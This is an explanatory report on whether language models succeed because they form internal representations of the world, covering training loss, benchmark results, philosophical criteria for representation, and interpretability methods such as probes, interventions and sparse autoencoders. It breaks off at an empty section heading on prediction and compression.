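# Do internal representations of the world explain why language models succeed?

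## What is there to explain about the success of language models?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to translate, write software, answer questions and, lately, work on open problems in mathematics. Developers choose a model's design and training goal, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model until it scores well on that goal. Nobody writes down the rules by which the model does these tasks. Although the training goal concerns text, models succeed at many tasks that concern other things, such as mathematics, and researchers and philosophers disagree about what the procedure has produced. One common answer is that training gave the model internal states that stand for features of the world, and that the model succeeds because it uses them.

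### From text to probabilities

Before a model processes a text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model is an artificial neural network, a large set of simple units arranged in successive layers. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

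Given the prompt "The cat sat on the", a language model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, which at this stage doesn't depend on the surrounding words. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's list with information from that token and the ones before it, so that the numbers for "sat" reflect that "cat" came before it. A small network in the layer then refines the result. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps a high one for "mat" and a very low one for "banana". The program picks a token with a fairly high probability, adds it to the prompt and runs the whole computation again, so it writes an essay one token at a time.

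A language model's weights result from training and stay fixed while the model answers. Its activations are the numbers that the network computes at each layer for one particular input, so they change with every prompt. The hypothesis about representation in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) is that the activations, not the weights, might refer to things and be true or false of them.

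### What training rewards

Training begins with pretraining. The developers feed the model stretches of existing text, often trillions of words from websites, books and other sources, and at each position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The procedure then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, the predictive loss:

$$
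\text{loss}_i = -\log_2 P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})
$$

The bar means "given", so the formula uses the probability that the model gave to the actual token, given all the tokens before it. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1/4, the loss is 2 bits; at 1/2 it is 1 bit, and at certainty it is zero. A probability of 1/1024 gives a loss of 10 bits, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. After each batch of text, the procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this step many times produces a base model, which is a model after pretraining and before any later training.

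A base model continues text, which can make it awkward to use. Bowman (2023) points out in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that if it is given an instruction, it may write more instructions of the same sort. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then with preference fine-tuning. In this second stage, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

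The formula contains no term for truth. If a web page in the training data contains "the Earth is flat", the model lowers its loss by raising the probability of "flat". Preference fine-tuning rewards the answers raters like, which may or may not be true. Goldstein and Levinstein state the resulting doubt, that there is "no direct pressure to represent the world nor to represent truth". A model that correctly answers questions about chemistry or geography therefore does something that neither training objective explicitly requires.

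Some critics go further and conclude that a system trained to predict tokens can only predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. These critics overlook the later training and treat the training goal as a full description of what the system does. A goal may not determine how a network meets it, so one has to study the trained network to find out.

### How far the success goes

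Developers can forecast a model's loss far better than its abilities. Bowman reports that developers could use trends in small models to predict accurately how well a much larger model would predict text, but not when specific skills would appear: often a model consistently failed at a task, while a model built in the same way but five or ten times larger did well. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could learn a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, but OpenAI appears to have discovered this only after training it.

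The most striking recent case is in mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, maintains a set of very hard problems called FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days; Tier 4 consists of 43 exceptionally difficult problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 97.6% on this tier, against 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

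Several facts limit what one can infer from the score. OpenAI reported it, and it is the best result at any level of computing effort. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so those problems might have influenced training. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* offers a partial check, using an older version of Tier 4 for which OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, whereas a leak should have raised the score on the problems OpenAI could see. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and it concerns an earlier model.

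The test conditions matter even more for this report's question. In Epoch's own set-up, models may run Python code while they work, so the successful results come from a network combined with a powerful calculator. The grader checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. We also can't credit the result to text prediction alone. Millière and Buckner note that the most advanced models receive additional training that teaches them to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI lists reinforcement learning (training by reward) among the sources of Astra's abilities.

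Unsolved problems come closer to ruling out that a model remembered the answer. For more than a decade, the best known result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and OpenAI says that Astra helped to lower it to 186. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao to caution that companies publish successes and not failures, that the amount of human guidance is often unclear, and that part of a "new" solution may already exist in the literature. Their own test fixes the problems in advance: 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove them without human help in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra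 resolved two of the conjectures (3%), and four other AI systems resolved none.

Language models' success is uneven. On Epoch's combined scores, Astra leads in mathematics but trails a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Millière and Buckner describe a stranger contrast, in which models that solved advanced mathematics problems could still fail on variants of the old trick question about whether a kilogram of metal outweighs a kilogram of feathers. They warn against treating a high score as proof of the underlying ability, since a model may have been trained on similar questions or may exploit an accidental pattern in the test. Failures need the same caution, because they may have causes unrelated to the ability. A good explanation of success should allow for both high scores without the ability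 and failures despite it.

### The explanation in five steps

According to the representational explanation, language models succeed because training gave them internal states that stand for features, and they use these states to choose outputs. A feature is a thing or property, such as an object's location, that a state may stand for. Roughly, a state counts as a representation if it carries information about a feature, the system uses the state because of that information, and the state can be wrong.

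1. Training rewards good outputs: high probabilities for the tokens that actually come next and, later, answers that raters prefer.
2. Tracking features of the world helps a model to produce such outputs.
3. Training therefore builds internal states that track those features.
4. The model uses these states to choose its outputs.
5. This is why the model succeeds.

This invented story illustrates the steps: "Maria put the key in the drawer. Later she moved it to the shelf. When she needed the key, she went to the …" A model that registers both places, but not where the key is now, might give "drawer" and "shelf" a probability of 1/2 each. Its loss is then 1 bit when "shelf" comes next. A model with an internal state that tracks the key's location might give "shelf" a probability of 0.9, which reduces the loss to about 0.15 bits. Step 2 is the claim that tracking the location reduces loss in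 this way. According to step 3, training pushes the weights towards such reductions and so will produce a pattern of activations that varies with the key's location. According to step 4, this pattern is what raises the probability of "shelf", so changing it to the pattern for "drawer" should change the output accordingly.

The steps do not follow automatically from one another, and the "therefore" in step 3 is the riskiest inference. Even if a state would be useful, training may not produce it, because a simpler method may lower the loss just as well. In the story about Maria, the rule "choose the place mentioned last" gives the right answer without tracking the key. The rule fails if Maria then puts her glasses in the drawer, because it gives "drawer" while the key is still on the shelf. Step 4 can fail even where step 3 holds, since a network may contain information that it never uses.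 Step 5 is a matter of degree, since a state may contribute to some answers but explain little of the overall success.

Each rival account implies that a step in the argument is false. If the model relies on stored text, step 3 is false, because training filled something like a look-up table, a list of inputs with their outputs, and built no states that track features. The pure case is Ned Block's imaginary "Blockhead", a machine that holds intelligent conversations by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges. If word statistics explain the model's success, step 2 is false, because the patterns in which words occur together are enough for good outputs and tracking the world adds nothing. Step 3 is also false if success depends on similarity to training examples. The model then does well near familiar cases and badly far from them, and similarity, rather than tracked features,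 explains its success. If the model relies on heuristics, which are narrow rules like the one about the last-mentioned place, step 4 is false, because a large collection of such rules determines the outputs even if a researcher can read the key's location off the activations.

Explanations based on the training goal and the training data challenge step 5. Millière and Buckner observe that if the training text contains thousands of chess games, it is not very mysterious that a model can produce plausible chess moves. Someone might then think that no account of the model's inner states is needed. Another objection keeps the five-step structure and grants that models have internal states and use them, but holds that these states track features of text rather than of the world. On this view, steps 2 and 3 claim too much.

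These positions conflict less than they seem to. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that representations partly drive the behaviour of models in some cases, against the view that memorisation and look-up drive it entirely. A model that recites a famous speech from memory is therefore no counterexample. But because the claim is limited to some cases, good evidence that a model represents one feature does not show that representations account for its score on a mathematics test.

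### Representation without belief or consciousness

Whether language models have minds is a separate question from whether internal representations explain their success, though people who deny that the models have minds sometimes think they are also rejecting the representational explanation. A thermometer carries information about temperature, but nobody supposes that it believes anything. Representation requires more than a thermometer has, but it does not require experience. Yetman bases his account on the unconscious mechanisms studied in cognitive science, such as the inner map an animal uses to find its way, and he stays neutral on whether the representations in language models amount to beliefs, knowledge or understanding.

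Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar distinction, arguing that on nearly every theory of belief and desire, a believer needs stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations. They find strong evidence that language models have the representations, but are undecided about the dispositions. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they have plans of action, but their outputs may not be stable enough for goals to be the best explanation.

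## What counts as a representation, and how can one be tested for?

Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" as another word for "activation". In that sense, every network with a layer between input and output has representations, even if it has learned nothing. Saying that a model succeeds because it has them is therefore empty. In *Must cognition be representational?*, Ramsey (2015) made a similar complaint about cognitive scientists' habit of defining cognition as whatever involves representations. If a model must contain representations to be accepted as a model of the mind, its builders have a motive to stretch the word. Ramsey thinks they stretched it to cover almost any inner state that responds to the input and affects the output. He argued that this was turning the representational theory of mind into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which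 he called vacuous.

Ramsey thinks that people who believe in mental representations should object most strongly to a loose definition of them, since a representational theory should be a hypothesis that could turn out false and that competes with theories without representations. He doesn't conclude that minds lack representations. For language models too, a useful definition has to exclude some activations, and a useful test has to be able to give a negative result.

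### Harding's three criteria and Yetman's four conditions

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts by dividing a network at one of its layers. The layers up to that point turn an input into activations, and the later layers turn the activations into an output. She also specifies a task, meaning a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. On her account, the activations at the chosen layer represent a property of the inputs if they meet three criteria:

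1. The activations carry information about the property.
2. The network uses this information to perform the task.
3. The activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for a given input.

Grammatical number, the difference between singular and plural, is a convenient example. After "The man with the children", a model should give "is" a high probability and "are" a low one, although the plural noun "children" is closer to the verb. One might explain a model's success by saying that it represents the subject as singular. By Harding's criteria, this claim means that some activations vary with the number of the subject, that the later layers use this variation to choose the verb form, and that the activations could mark a singular subject as plural by mistake.

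Yetman proposes four conditions for an internal state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature (information), and the system must be able to use that information (exploitability). Using it must enable the system to deal robustly with the feature, so that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt its behaviour (behaviour), and the state must be part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour (role). His running example is a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the type of ink at the factory that printed it. A driver's turns depend on what the map shows about the streets, but nothing the driver does depends on the ink, so the map represents only the streets. Someone who could use the map only to soak up spilled milk would not be exploiting its information.

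Yetman considers his conditions jointly sufficient and leaves open whether each is necessary. Harding describes hers as building blocks for a theory, though she says experimenters can treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient. The two accounts have much in common but differ on tasks and error.

On Harding's definition, activations represent something only relative to a particular task, such as representing grammatical number for the purpose of choosing verb forms. She ties representation to a task partly to avoid the question of what ultimately makes a state about one thing rather than another. Yetman objects that this makes representations explain too little. Someone with a map of Toronto can get between any two points in the city, and having the map helps explain all of these trips. Yetman's broader notion is more relevant to language models because they perform many tasks. But any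 experiment uses particular inputs and a particular measure of success, as Harding's definition requires. A researcher who has shown that a model represents a feature in one task therefore still has to check whether the same state plays the same role in others.

Harding includes her third criterion, on error, because people want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Yetman leaves it out. Whether a representation leads to success depends on how the system uses it as well as on its accuracy. A map that gets only Toronto's highways right works perfectly well for a driver who uses only highways. An accurate map will still mislead a driver who lines it up the wrong way round.

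These cases refute the idea that correct representations always bring success and incorrect ones failure. They don't refute Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible, and she grants that an error will typically, though not always, make the output worse. The highway driver's map is still wrong about the side streets. The criterion is also worth keeping because it separates representing something from merely varying with it. Smoke varies with fire, but smoke from a stage machine isn't a mistake about fire, whereas a fire alarm set off by that smoke is wrong.

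### How much information a state carries

Harding and Yetman both measure information with a quantity called mutual information. For a feature $Z$ and an internal state $R$, it is

$$
I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R)
$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the feature, the average uncertainty about it before seeing the state, and $H(Z \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is how much uncertainty the state removes.

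Suppose that half the sentences in a collection have singular subjects and half have plural ones. The entropy of number is then 1 bit. Suppose also that some state takes one of two values, and that it matches the number of the subject in 90% of sentences, with errors equally common in both directions. The remaining uncertainty is

$$
H(Z \mid R) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}
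$$

so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about number. A state that always matched would carry 1 bit, and one that matched half the time would carry none.

A state that matched in only 10% of sentences would also carry 0.53 bits, because anyone who knew about the mismatch could reverse each reading and be right 90% of the time. Whether a given value of the state means "singular" or "plural" therefore depends on how the rest of the network responds to it, not on the amount of information. Mutual information is also symmetrical, as Yetman notes, so the subject's number carries as much information about the state as the state does about the number. Since nobody thinks that nouns represent activations, representation must require more than information.

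### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Yetman shows the limits of behavioural evidence with a story about a driver called Maha. She is driving home from work on a route she knows by heart when her partner phones and asks her to pick up their children from school. She has never driven to the school from there, but she arrives home with the children.

Maha's arrival at the school does not show that she used a map, either on her phone or in her head, though that is the natural explanation. She could have found the school without one by trying every possible route, or by always turning right when lost, in a town where this happens to lead to the school from any starting point. Whether a narrow rule like this could itself count as a representation is a separate dispute. Failure to reach the school would not show that she had no map, because the map might contain a small mistake or roadworks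 might have closed every route.

More observations would narrow the possibilities. If the council closed one of the right turns and Maha still reached the school, the right-turn rule would no longer explain her success. Linguists design tests of language models on the same principle. Millière and Buckner describe a common one, in which researchers give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will prefer "is". Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text in which the verb stands right next to its subject. The nearest-noun rule works perfectly on such text, yet the models still chose the correct verb form when many words came between subject and verb.

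That result makes one narrow rule implausible, but it doesn't rule out others, such as agreement with the first noun in the sentence, which also gives "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Researchers can construct sentences where this rule fails too, but they can't list every possible rule in advance. They can, however, look inside the network, which is much harder to do with Maha.

### Reading a state with a probe

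A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a feature from a model's activations. To probe for grammatical number, for example, they run the model on many sentences whose subjects they have labelled as singular or plural, and record the activations at one layer. They train the probe to predict the label from these activations alone, and then test it on activations from new sentences.

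The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$
P(\text{plural}) = \sigma(w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \cdots + w_dh_d + b)
$$

The $h$'s are the activations, training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the function $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. If we treat the activations as the coordinates of a point in $d$-dimensional space, the weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far the point lies along it.

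A non-linear probe is a small network, and can detect patterns that no weighted sum can. For example, if a layer has two activations and the subject is plural whenever exactly one of them is positive, no straight line separates the plural cases from the singular ones. A linear probe therefore fails, but a network with one intermediate layer can learn the rule.

A probe's score also gives a minimum for the mutual information. Harding, drawing on work by Pimentel and colleagues, points out that a probe's expected loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations. It follows that

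$$
I(Z;R) \geq H(Z) - \text{loss of the probe}
$$

If a probe for number has an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. If its loss is 1 bit, the formula gives a lower bound of zero, which holds for any activations. A probe's success is thus much better evidence that information is present than its failure is that information is absent. Yetman compares probing to a scavenger hunt in which an adult can surely follow any clues that a child can, and perhaps some that a child can't. He concludes that if a small linear probe can extract the information, so could the later layers of a large network, so a successful simple probe supports exploitability as well as information.

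A failed probe may also mean that the researchers chose the wrong labels. In Othello-GPT, a small model trained on records of Othello games, linear probes failed to tell black squares from white ones but succeeded when other researchers relabelled the squares as "mine" and "yours".

### Probes that are too powerful

Complex probes create the opposite problem. Activations preserve most of the information in the input, so a sufficiently powerful probe may learn to compute whether the subject is singular or plural, as it could from the original sentence. Its success then shows very little about the model.

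Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check called a control task. As Harding describes it, they keep the activations but randomly assign one label to each type of input, so "dog" might always get the label A and "cats" the label B. Because the labels follow no pattern, a probe can learn them only by memorising them. If a certain kind of probe does well on this task, its success on the real task may also be due to memorisation, and the researchers should choose a weaker kind. Harding also recommends using the smallest probe of a given type that can do the real task.

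These precautions limit how much the probe itself can contribute to the result, but they can't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Harding observes that researchers who reject memorising probes assume that the model's own later layers don't use the information by memorising either. Researchers who prefer linear probes similarly assume that later layers read information linearly. Some evidence supports this, but Harding regards the full set of constraints on a good probe as an open problem.

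### The truth probes that failed on "not"

A probe can also be accurate because it has found some feature other than the intended one. In the best-known example, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) gave a language model simple true and false statements, and trained probes on the model's activations to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the procedure with LLaMA on six sets of statements, and according to Yetman their probes classified between 72% and 97% correctly. Their accuracy might suggest that the model internally marks statements as true or false.

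Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations like "Paris is not the capital of France". In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recall that when they added negations, the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Guessing would give about 50%. The probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences.

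The probes had found something that coincided with truth in the original statements but not in statements containing the word "not". A probe that detected whether "Paris" and "capital of France" often occur together would behave this way, although nobody has shown that the probes learned this. Adding negations to the training data removes only one such coincidence. Herrmann and Levinstein list several properties that nearly always go with truth in any set of settled facts, such as being easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners.

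They therefore propose that a state should meet four requirements before anyone treats it as a belief. Readings of it should be accurate on facts the model can be expected to know (accuracy). They should also be consistent, so that a sentence and its negation aren't both read as true (coherence). The same reading method should work across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic (uniformity), and the model should rely on the state when it chooses its output (use). No single requirement is enough. Burns and colleagues, for example, looked for states that satisfy a version of coherence, but a state that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can satisfy it about as well as one that tracks "this is true". Uniformity also helps with the dispute about tasks, because it tests whether a state that stands for a feature in one setting does so in others.

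Yetman replies that the failure doesn't discredit probes. If every probe for truth fails, that is some evidence that the activations carry no information about truth or anything correlated with it. If a probe succeeds, the activations carry information about truth, even if only through a correlated feature. He compares this to vision, where cells in the visual cortex respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain treats their activity as information about objects.

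This reply successfully defends the information condition, but the comparison with vision works because the rest of the brain uses those cells to deal with objects. Showing something similar for truth requires knowing how the language model uses the state, and we can't learn that from a probe.

### Changing a state and watching the output

To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers change those activations while the model is running. If the model uses information about grammatical number to choose verb forms, removing that information should disrupt those choices and little else.

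Harding requires an intervention to make the output worse in the way that the representation's supposed content predicts. She credits a reviewer of her article with an example that shows why. Suppose that after "The man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" a probability of 1%. If an intervention removes the information about number and the two words end up at 50% each, the model was using that information. If the probabilities instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the output may be worse, but the verb is still singular. The intervention has damaged something to do with tense, so the result is no evidence that the model uses information about number.

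Lasri and colleagues (2022) did this kind of experiment by erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations. They used iterative null-space projection, which removes the part of the activations that a linear probe for number relies on. They then trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process until linear probes could no longer find the feature. Millière and Buckner report that this directly impaired the model's ability to match verbs to subjects.

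The technique has two weaknesses. It removes only what linear probes can find, so some information may survive. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found that a non-linear probe could still recover the feature afterwards. It may also remove too much, because a single set of activations can carry information about many features, and the directions that encode them often overlap. If erasing number also scrambles the model's information about which word is the subject, the model will choose the wrong verb form for a reason unrelated to number.

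Harding's remedy for this second weakness is to train further probes for other features that might matter, such as the sentence's grammatical structure, and to accept an intervention only if it leaves those probes' readings roughly unchanged. Elazar and colleagues (2020) instead removed the same number of directions at random and compared the damage with that of the real intervention. If the random removal does as much harm, little can be concluded about the feature. These checks can't cover every feature, since someone has to think of a feature before training a probe for it, so a successful intervention is strong evidence but never conclusive.

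Researchers can also change a feature rather than erase it. If the probe has found a direction for number, they can add a vector that moves the activations from the singular side to the plural side, which should make "are" more likely than "is". Or they can run the model on a second sentence that begins "The men with the children", copy the activations from that run into the same place in the first run, and see whether the verb changes. Copying doesn't need a probe, but it requires pairs of sentences that differ in only one respect. Such pairs are easy to write for grammatical number but hard for most other features.

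### Testing for a mistake

Harding's third criterion needs a different experiment, which starts from the model's failures. In her hypothetical example, BERT, an older language model, wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, possibly because it treats the noun "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher would change the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while leaving everything else as it was. The explanation passes if BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

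The same test works for grammatical number. Suppose a model wrongly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". Its activations may mark the subject as singular, or they may correctly mark it as plural while later layers use the number of the nearest noun instead. The researcher first reads the activations with a probe that has proved reliable on other sentences. If the probe's output is "singular", the researcher changes the activations to encode "plural" and checks whether "are" becomes more likely. If it does, the model had misrepresented the subject's number; otherwise, the error has another cause.

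The order of these steps matters. If the probe already reads the state as "plural", pushing the state further in that direction might also raise the probability of "are", so the improvement would not show that the state had been wrong. The probe also needs to be reliable on other sentences, because otherwise the model might have no representation of number at all, rather than an incorrect one. Harding points out that copying activations from another sentence is a poor way to run this test, because it assumes that the model represented that sentence correctly.

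### When nothing changes, and when everything fits

Sometimes an intervention on a state has no effect even though the model uses the state, because networks often contain backups. If two states can each produce the right verb form, removing one makes no difference. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. Nobody can rerun the fire without one of its causes, but researchers can rerun a model on the same input and remove a different state each time. If the output stays the same after each single removal, both states may be causes or neither may be, and researchers have to remove both together to find out which.

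Harding warns that a large intervention may push the activations so far from their usual values that the model behaves strangely for unrelated reasons, especially if many layers follow. She suggests making the smallest change that has the desired effect on the probes, and checking how it alters the prediction at each later layer instead of only at the final output.

Yetman adds that other sciences face the same difficulties. Neuroscientists who stimulate part of a brain with magnetic pulses have to deal with backup mechanisms and side effects, and they still learn about causes. The comparison is reasonable, but it shows only that the difficulties are common. To tell whether a particular experiment has dealt with them, one has to check its controls.

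A more fundamental objection applies to experiments that compare a network with a whole algorithm. A researcher might propose that a model finds the subject, determines its number and then picks the verb form. To test this, the researcher maps each step to a pattern of activations and checks whether changing the pattern affects the model's output in the same way that changing the step would affect the algorithm's. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that if the map can be any non-linear function, one can match any algorithm to a network. A perfect match then provides no evidence about how the network works.

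Interventions were supposed to solve the problem of the over-powerful probe, but they have the same problem, because a sufficiently complicated map can itself perform the algorithm. Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but it assumes that networks store their information linearly. Harding's constraints on probes partly address the problem by requiring the map to be a plausible stand-in for what the later layers do. The objection is weak for a feature such as grammatical number, where a linear probe succeeds on new sentences and a small change along its direction shifts the verb as expected. It is much more serious when a researcher has to search through complicated maps to find one that fits.

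### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Linear probes work surprisingly often. Researchers hypothesize that this is because models represent features as directions in the space of activations. The units in each layer compute weighted sums, so the next layer can easily use a feature in this form. For example, one direction might stand for plural subjects and another for French text, and how far the activations lie along each direction would show how strongly that feature is present.

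A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, and a language model probably needs to represent far more features than that. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied how small networks get around this limit by letting the directions of features overlap a little, so that the network can store more features than it has dimensions. They call this superposition.

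For example, suppose three arrows of length 1 start at the same point on a flat surface, 120 degrees apart, and each stands for a different feature. If only feature A is present, the activations lie at the tip of its arrow, so the reading is 1 along that arrow and −0.5 along each of the others. A network that ignores negative readings recovers A correctly, so two dimensions can store three features. If all three features are present, the arrows cancel out and the activations are the same as if none were. Superposition therefore works well when only a few of the possible features are present at once. This is plausible for text, since few passages are about the Golden Gate Bridge, chess openings and French verbs together.

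If models use superposition, a single activation will respond to several unrelated features, and looking at activations one by one will be confusing. A probe can still find a direction, but only for a feature that someone has thought to look for and has labelled examples of. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find directions without choosing the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations $h$ as a sum of directions from a long list:

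$$
h \approx b + a_1d_1 + a_2d_2 + \cdots + a_md_m
$$

The list of directions $d_1, \ldots, d_m$ is usually much longer than the number of activations. During training, the autoencoder incurs a penalty for rebuilding the activations inaccurately and a further penalty for using many directions at once, so for any given input most of the amounts $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ are zero. Researchers then look at the texts for which a particular direction has a high value and try to say what they have in common. (Confusingly, they often call the directions themselves "features".)

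To test for grammatical number, a researcher would look for a direction whose value is high when the subject is plural and low when it is singular. This direction would serve as a probe and need the same checks. The researcher would confirm the pattern on new sentences, then set the direction's value to zero and see whether this specifically impairs the model's use of verb forms.

Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Anthropic's large model Claude 3 Sonnet, using activations from about halfway through the network. They found many directions, including ones that seemed to correspond to the Golden Gate Bridge, transport infrastructure and brain science. When they fixed the bridge direction at ten times its normal maximum, the model brought up the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even identified itself as the bridge. When they set the brain science direction to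 a high value, the model named neuroscience instead of physics as the most interesting science.

Yetman thinks these states appear to meet all four of his conditions. The experiment shows that the directions can affect the output in ways that fit their supposed content. It is weaker evidence that the model depends on them in ordinary use, because it used ten times the normal maximum, the sort of extreme setting that Harding warns about. There would be more direct evidence of dependence if removing a direction at its normal strength made the model do worse on questions about the bridge.

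Sparse autoencoders are also open to question as a method. Yetman cites an earlier paper in which Millière and Buckner say that the method lacks a robust theoretical grounding compared with other techniques, and a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues found evidence that probes detect representations more reliably. The advantage of sparse autoencoders is that they can find features nobody thought to look for, so a sensible procedure is to use them to suggest candidates and then test these with probes and interventions.

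Researchers have also found interpretable-looking features in randomly initialised networks, which have had no training. Even random weights turn different inputs into different activations, so some directions will vary with the words or topics in the text. Comparing a trained model with an untrained copy therefore helps show how much of the apparent structure comes from the text and the method rather than from training.

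Harding's and Yetman's definitions both correctly rule out representations in an untrained network. The network may carry a lot of information about its input, but it can't perform the task, so an intervention can't disrupt good performance and the network's states can't enable robust behaviour.

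## Why would learning to predict text produce representations of the world?

Probes and interventions can show that a trained model has a representation, but they don't explain why training produced it. Pretraining rewards only accurate prediction of text. The usual explanation is that representing the world helps a model make those predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, whose next word is easier to predict for a model with some internal grasp of physics. Similarly, Chalmers (2023) argues in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* that a system predicting what people write about the New York subway will do much better if it has a robust model of the subway itself.

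### The argument and its premises

The argument supports steps 2 and 3 of the representational explanation, and it needs four premises:

1. What people write depends partly on what the world is like.
2. A predictor that tracks the relevant parts of the world can therefore reach a lower loss than one that doesn't.
3. The network is capable of having internal states that track those parts.
4. Training finds weights that produce such states.

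Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. It doesn't require texts to be true, since lies and mistakes also depend on the world, if less directly. The second is plausible for text as a whole but fails for some passages. A model can continue "once upon a", for example, if it has learned only the phrase. On the third, Chalmers thinks it plausible that transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models, can at least in principle contain deep and robust models of the world.

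The fourth premise is the least certain, and Chalmers supports it by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favours whatever raises fitness, yet it produced sight, flight and the ability to model surroundings, because these helped organisms survive and reproduce. Training that only reduces prediction error might likewise produce models of the world because they improve prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein think the resemblance is close, since weight settings that reduce error persist much as traits that raise fitness do. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training moves the weights directly towards lower error.

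However, evolution often produces something cruder than a model of the world. Goldstein and Levinstein mention toads, whose visual system has states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. These states spread because toads that had them caught more flies. A small dark pellet on a string would presumably trigger them too. Training may likewise produce a state that works well enough on the training text but is much simpler than the thing it helps to predict. Chalmers's claim allows for this. He argues that good enough optimisation over a broad enough range of text ought to lead to robust world models, but he leaves the question of whether existing models have them to experiments.

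### A coin of unknown bias

An artificial example makes the second premise precise. Suppose all text consists of records of coin tosses, written as H for heads and T for tails. For each record, someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the record doesn't include which coin they picked.

Before the first toss, the best forecast is a probability of 0.5 for heads, with a loss of 1 bit. Suppose the first toss is a head. The coin that favours heads produces this result nine times as often as the other, so the probability that it is the coin in use rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The best forecast of another head combines the two possibilities:

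$$
P(\text{H} \mid \text{H}) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82
$$

The expected loss on the second toss is then

$$
-0.82\log_2 0.82 - 0.18\log_2 0.18 \approx 0.68 \text{ bits}
$$

By symmetry, it is the same after a tail. The expected loss falls to about 0.59 bits after two tosses and then approaches 0.47 bits, the loss for someone who knows which coin is being tossed. Information about the hidden coin can therefore reduce the expected loss by up to about half a bit per toss.

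Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads coin by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the odds are $9^{h-t}$ to 1, so the order of the tosses doesn't matter. After 20 tosses, a predictor needs only the number of heads, which has 21 possible values. A look-up table of sequences would need $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 rows, and ten thousand training records would fill less than 1% of them. A predictor that counts heads can give the best forecast even for sequences that nobody has recorded.

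The count is a feature of the text, but it carries information about the coin because the coin's bias caused the letters. A predictor could turn the count into a forecast without any concept of a coin. The example shows why a state that tracks a hidden cause can be both more accurate and much smaller than a list of past cases, but it doesn't show that training a network would produce such a state.

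### Prediction and compression

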